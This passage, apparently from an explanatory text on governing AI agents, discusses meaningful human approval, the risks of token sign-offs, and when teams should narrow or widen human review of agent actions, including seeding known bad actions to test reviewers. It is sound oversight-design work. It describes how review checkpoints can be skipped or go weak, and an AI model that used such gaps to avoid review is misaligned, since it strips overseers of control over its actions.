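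Naming an approver isn't enough, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would trace responsibility to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. A reviewer with 14 seconds per action and no real power to refuse doesn't meet that standard. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Token approvals can also weaken the rights of the person affected. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. Green points out that a literal reading might let an organisation avoid this restriction by having someone approve each decision without examining it, but European regulators reject that reading in their guidance.

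Accountability doesn't always require approval for each action. A named manager can answer for 2,000 file edits if she decides what the agent may change, reads the audits and can shut it down. An individual approver is most useful for decisions that the person affected may want to contest, such as refusing a loan or cancelling a benefit.

### When to change how much people review

A team should narrow full review once the extra requests reduce reviewers' attention more than they improve coverage. The team can find that point by planting known bad actions among the requests and testing reviewers at different loads. Earlier signs may include reviewers approving long commands as fast as short ones, or users writing rules to skip the prompts. It's safer for the team to choose which prompts to drop than to let each user decide.

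The first actions to consider exempting from review are reversible ones for which careful audits have found little harm and reviewers stop almost nothing that the automated checker would let through. The team should exempt one kind at a time and keep auditing it. If reviewers often rightly refuse a kind of action, the team should keep reviewing it but shouldn't rely on refusals alone. Green argues that an algorithm that needs frequent overriding should be improved or withdrawn. For an agent, that could mean giving it clearer instructions or taking away its permission to attempt the action.

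Selective review needs widening when the evidence behind the selection no longer holds:

- The agent gets a new model, a new tool or access to another system, so its past record may not predict its mistakes.
- A random audit finds serious harm among actions that nobody reviewed.
- The automated checker suddenly blocks many more actions than usual, which may mean that the agent is confused or under attack.
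- A test of the backups fails, so deletions that the team had treated as reversible may be permanent.
- People affected by unreviewed decisions contest them and often turn out to be right.

The team can usually increase review for only the affected kind of action and reduce it again after new tests. If the action is irreversible and the possible loss is severe, one near miss justifies having a person approve every action of that kind, because the next mistake could cause that loss before an audit finds a pattern.
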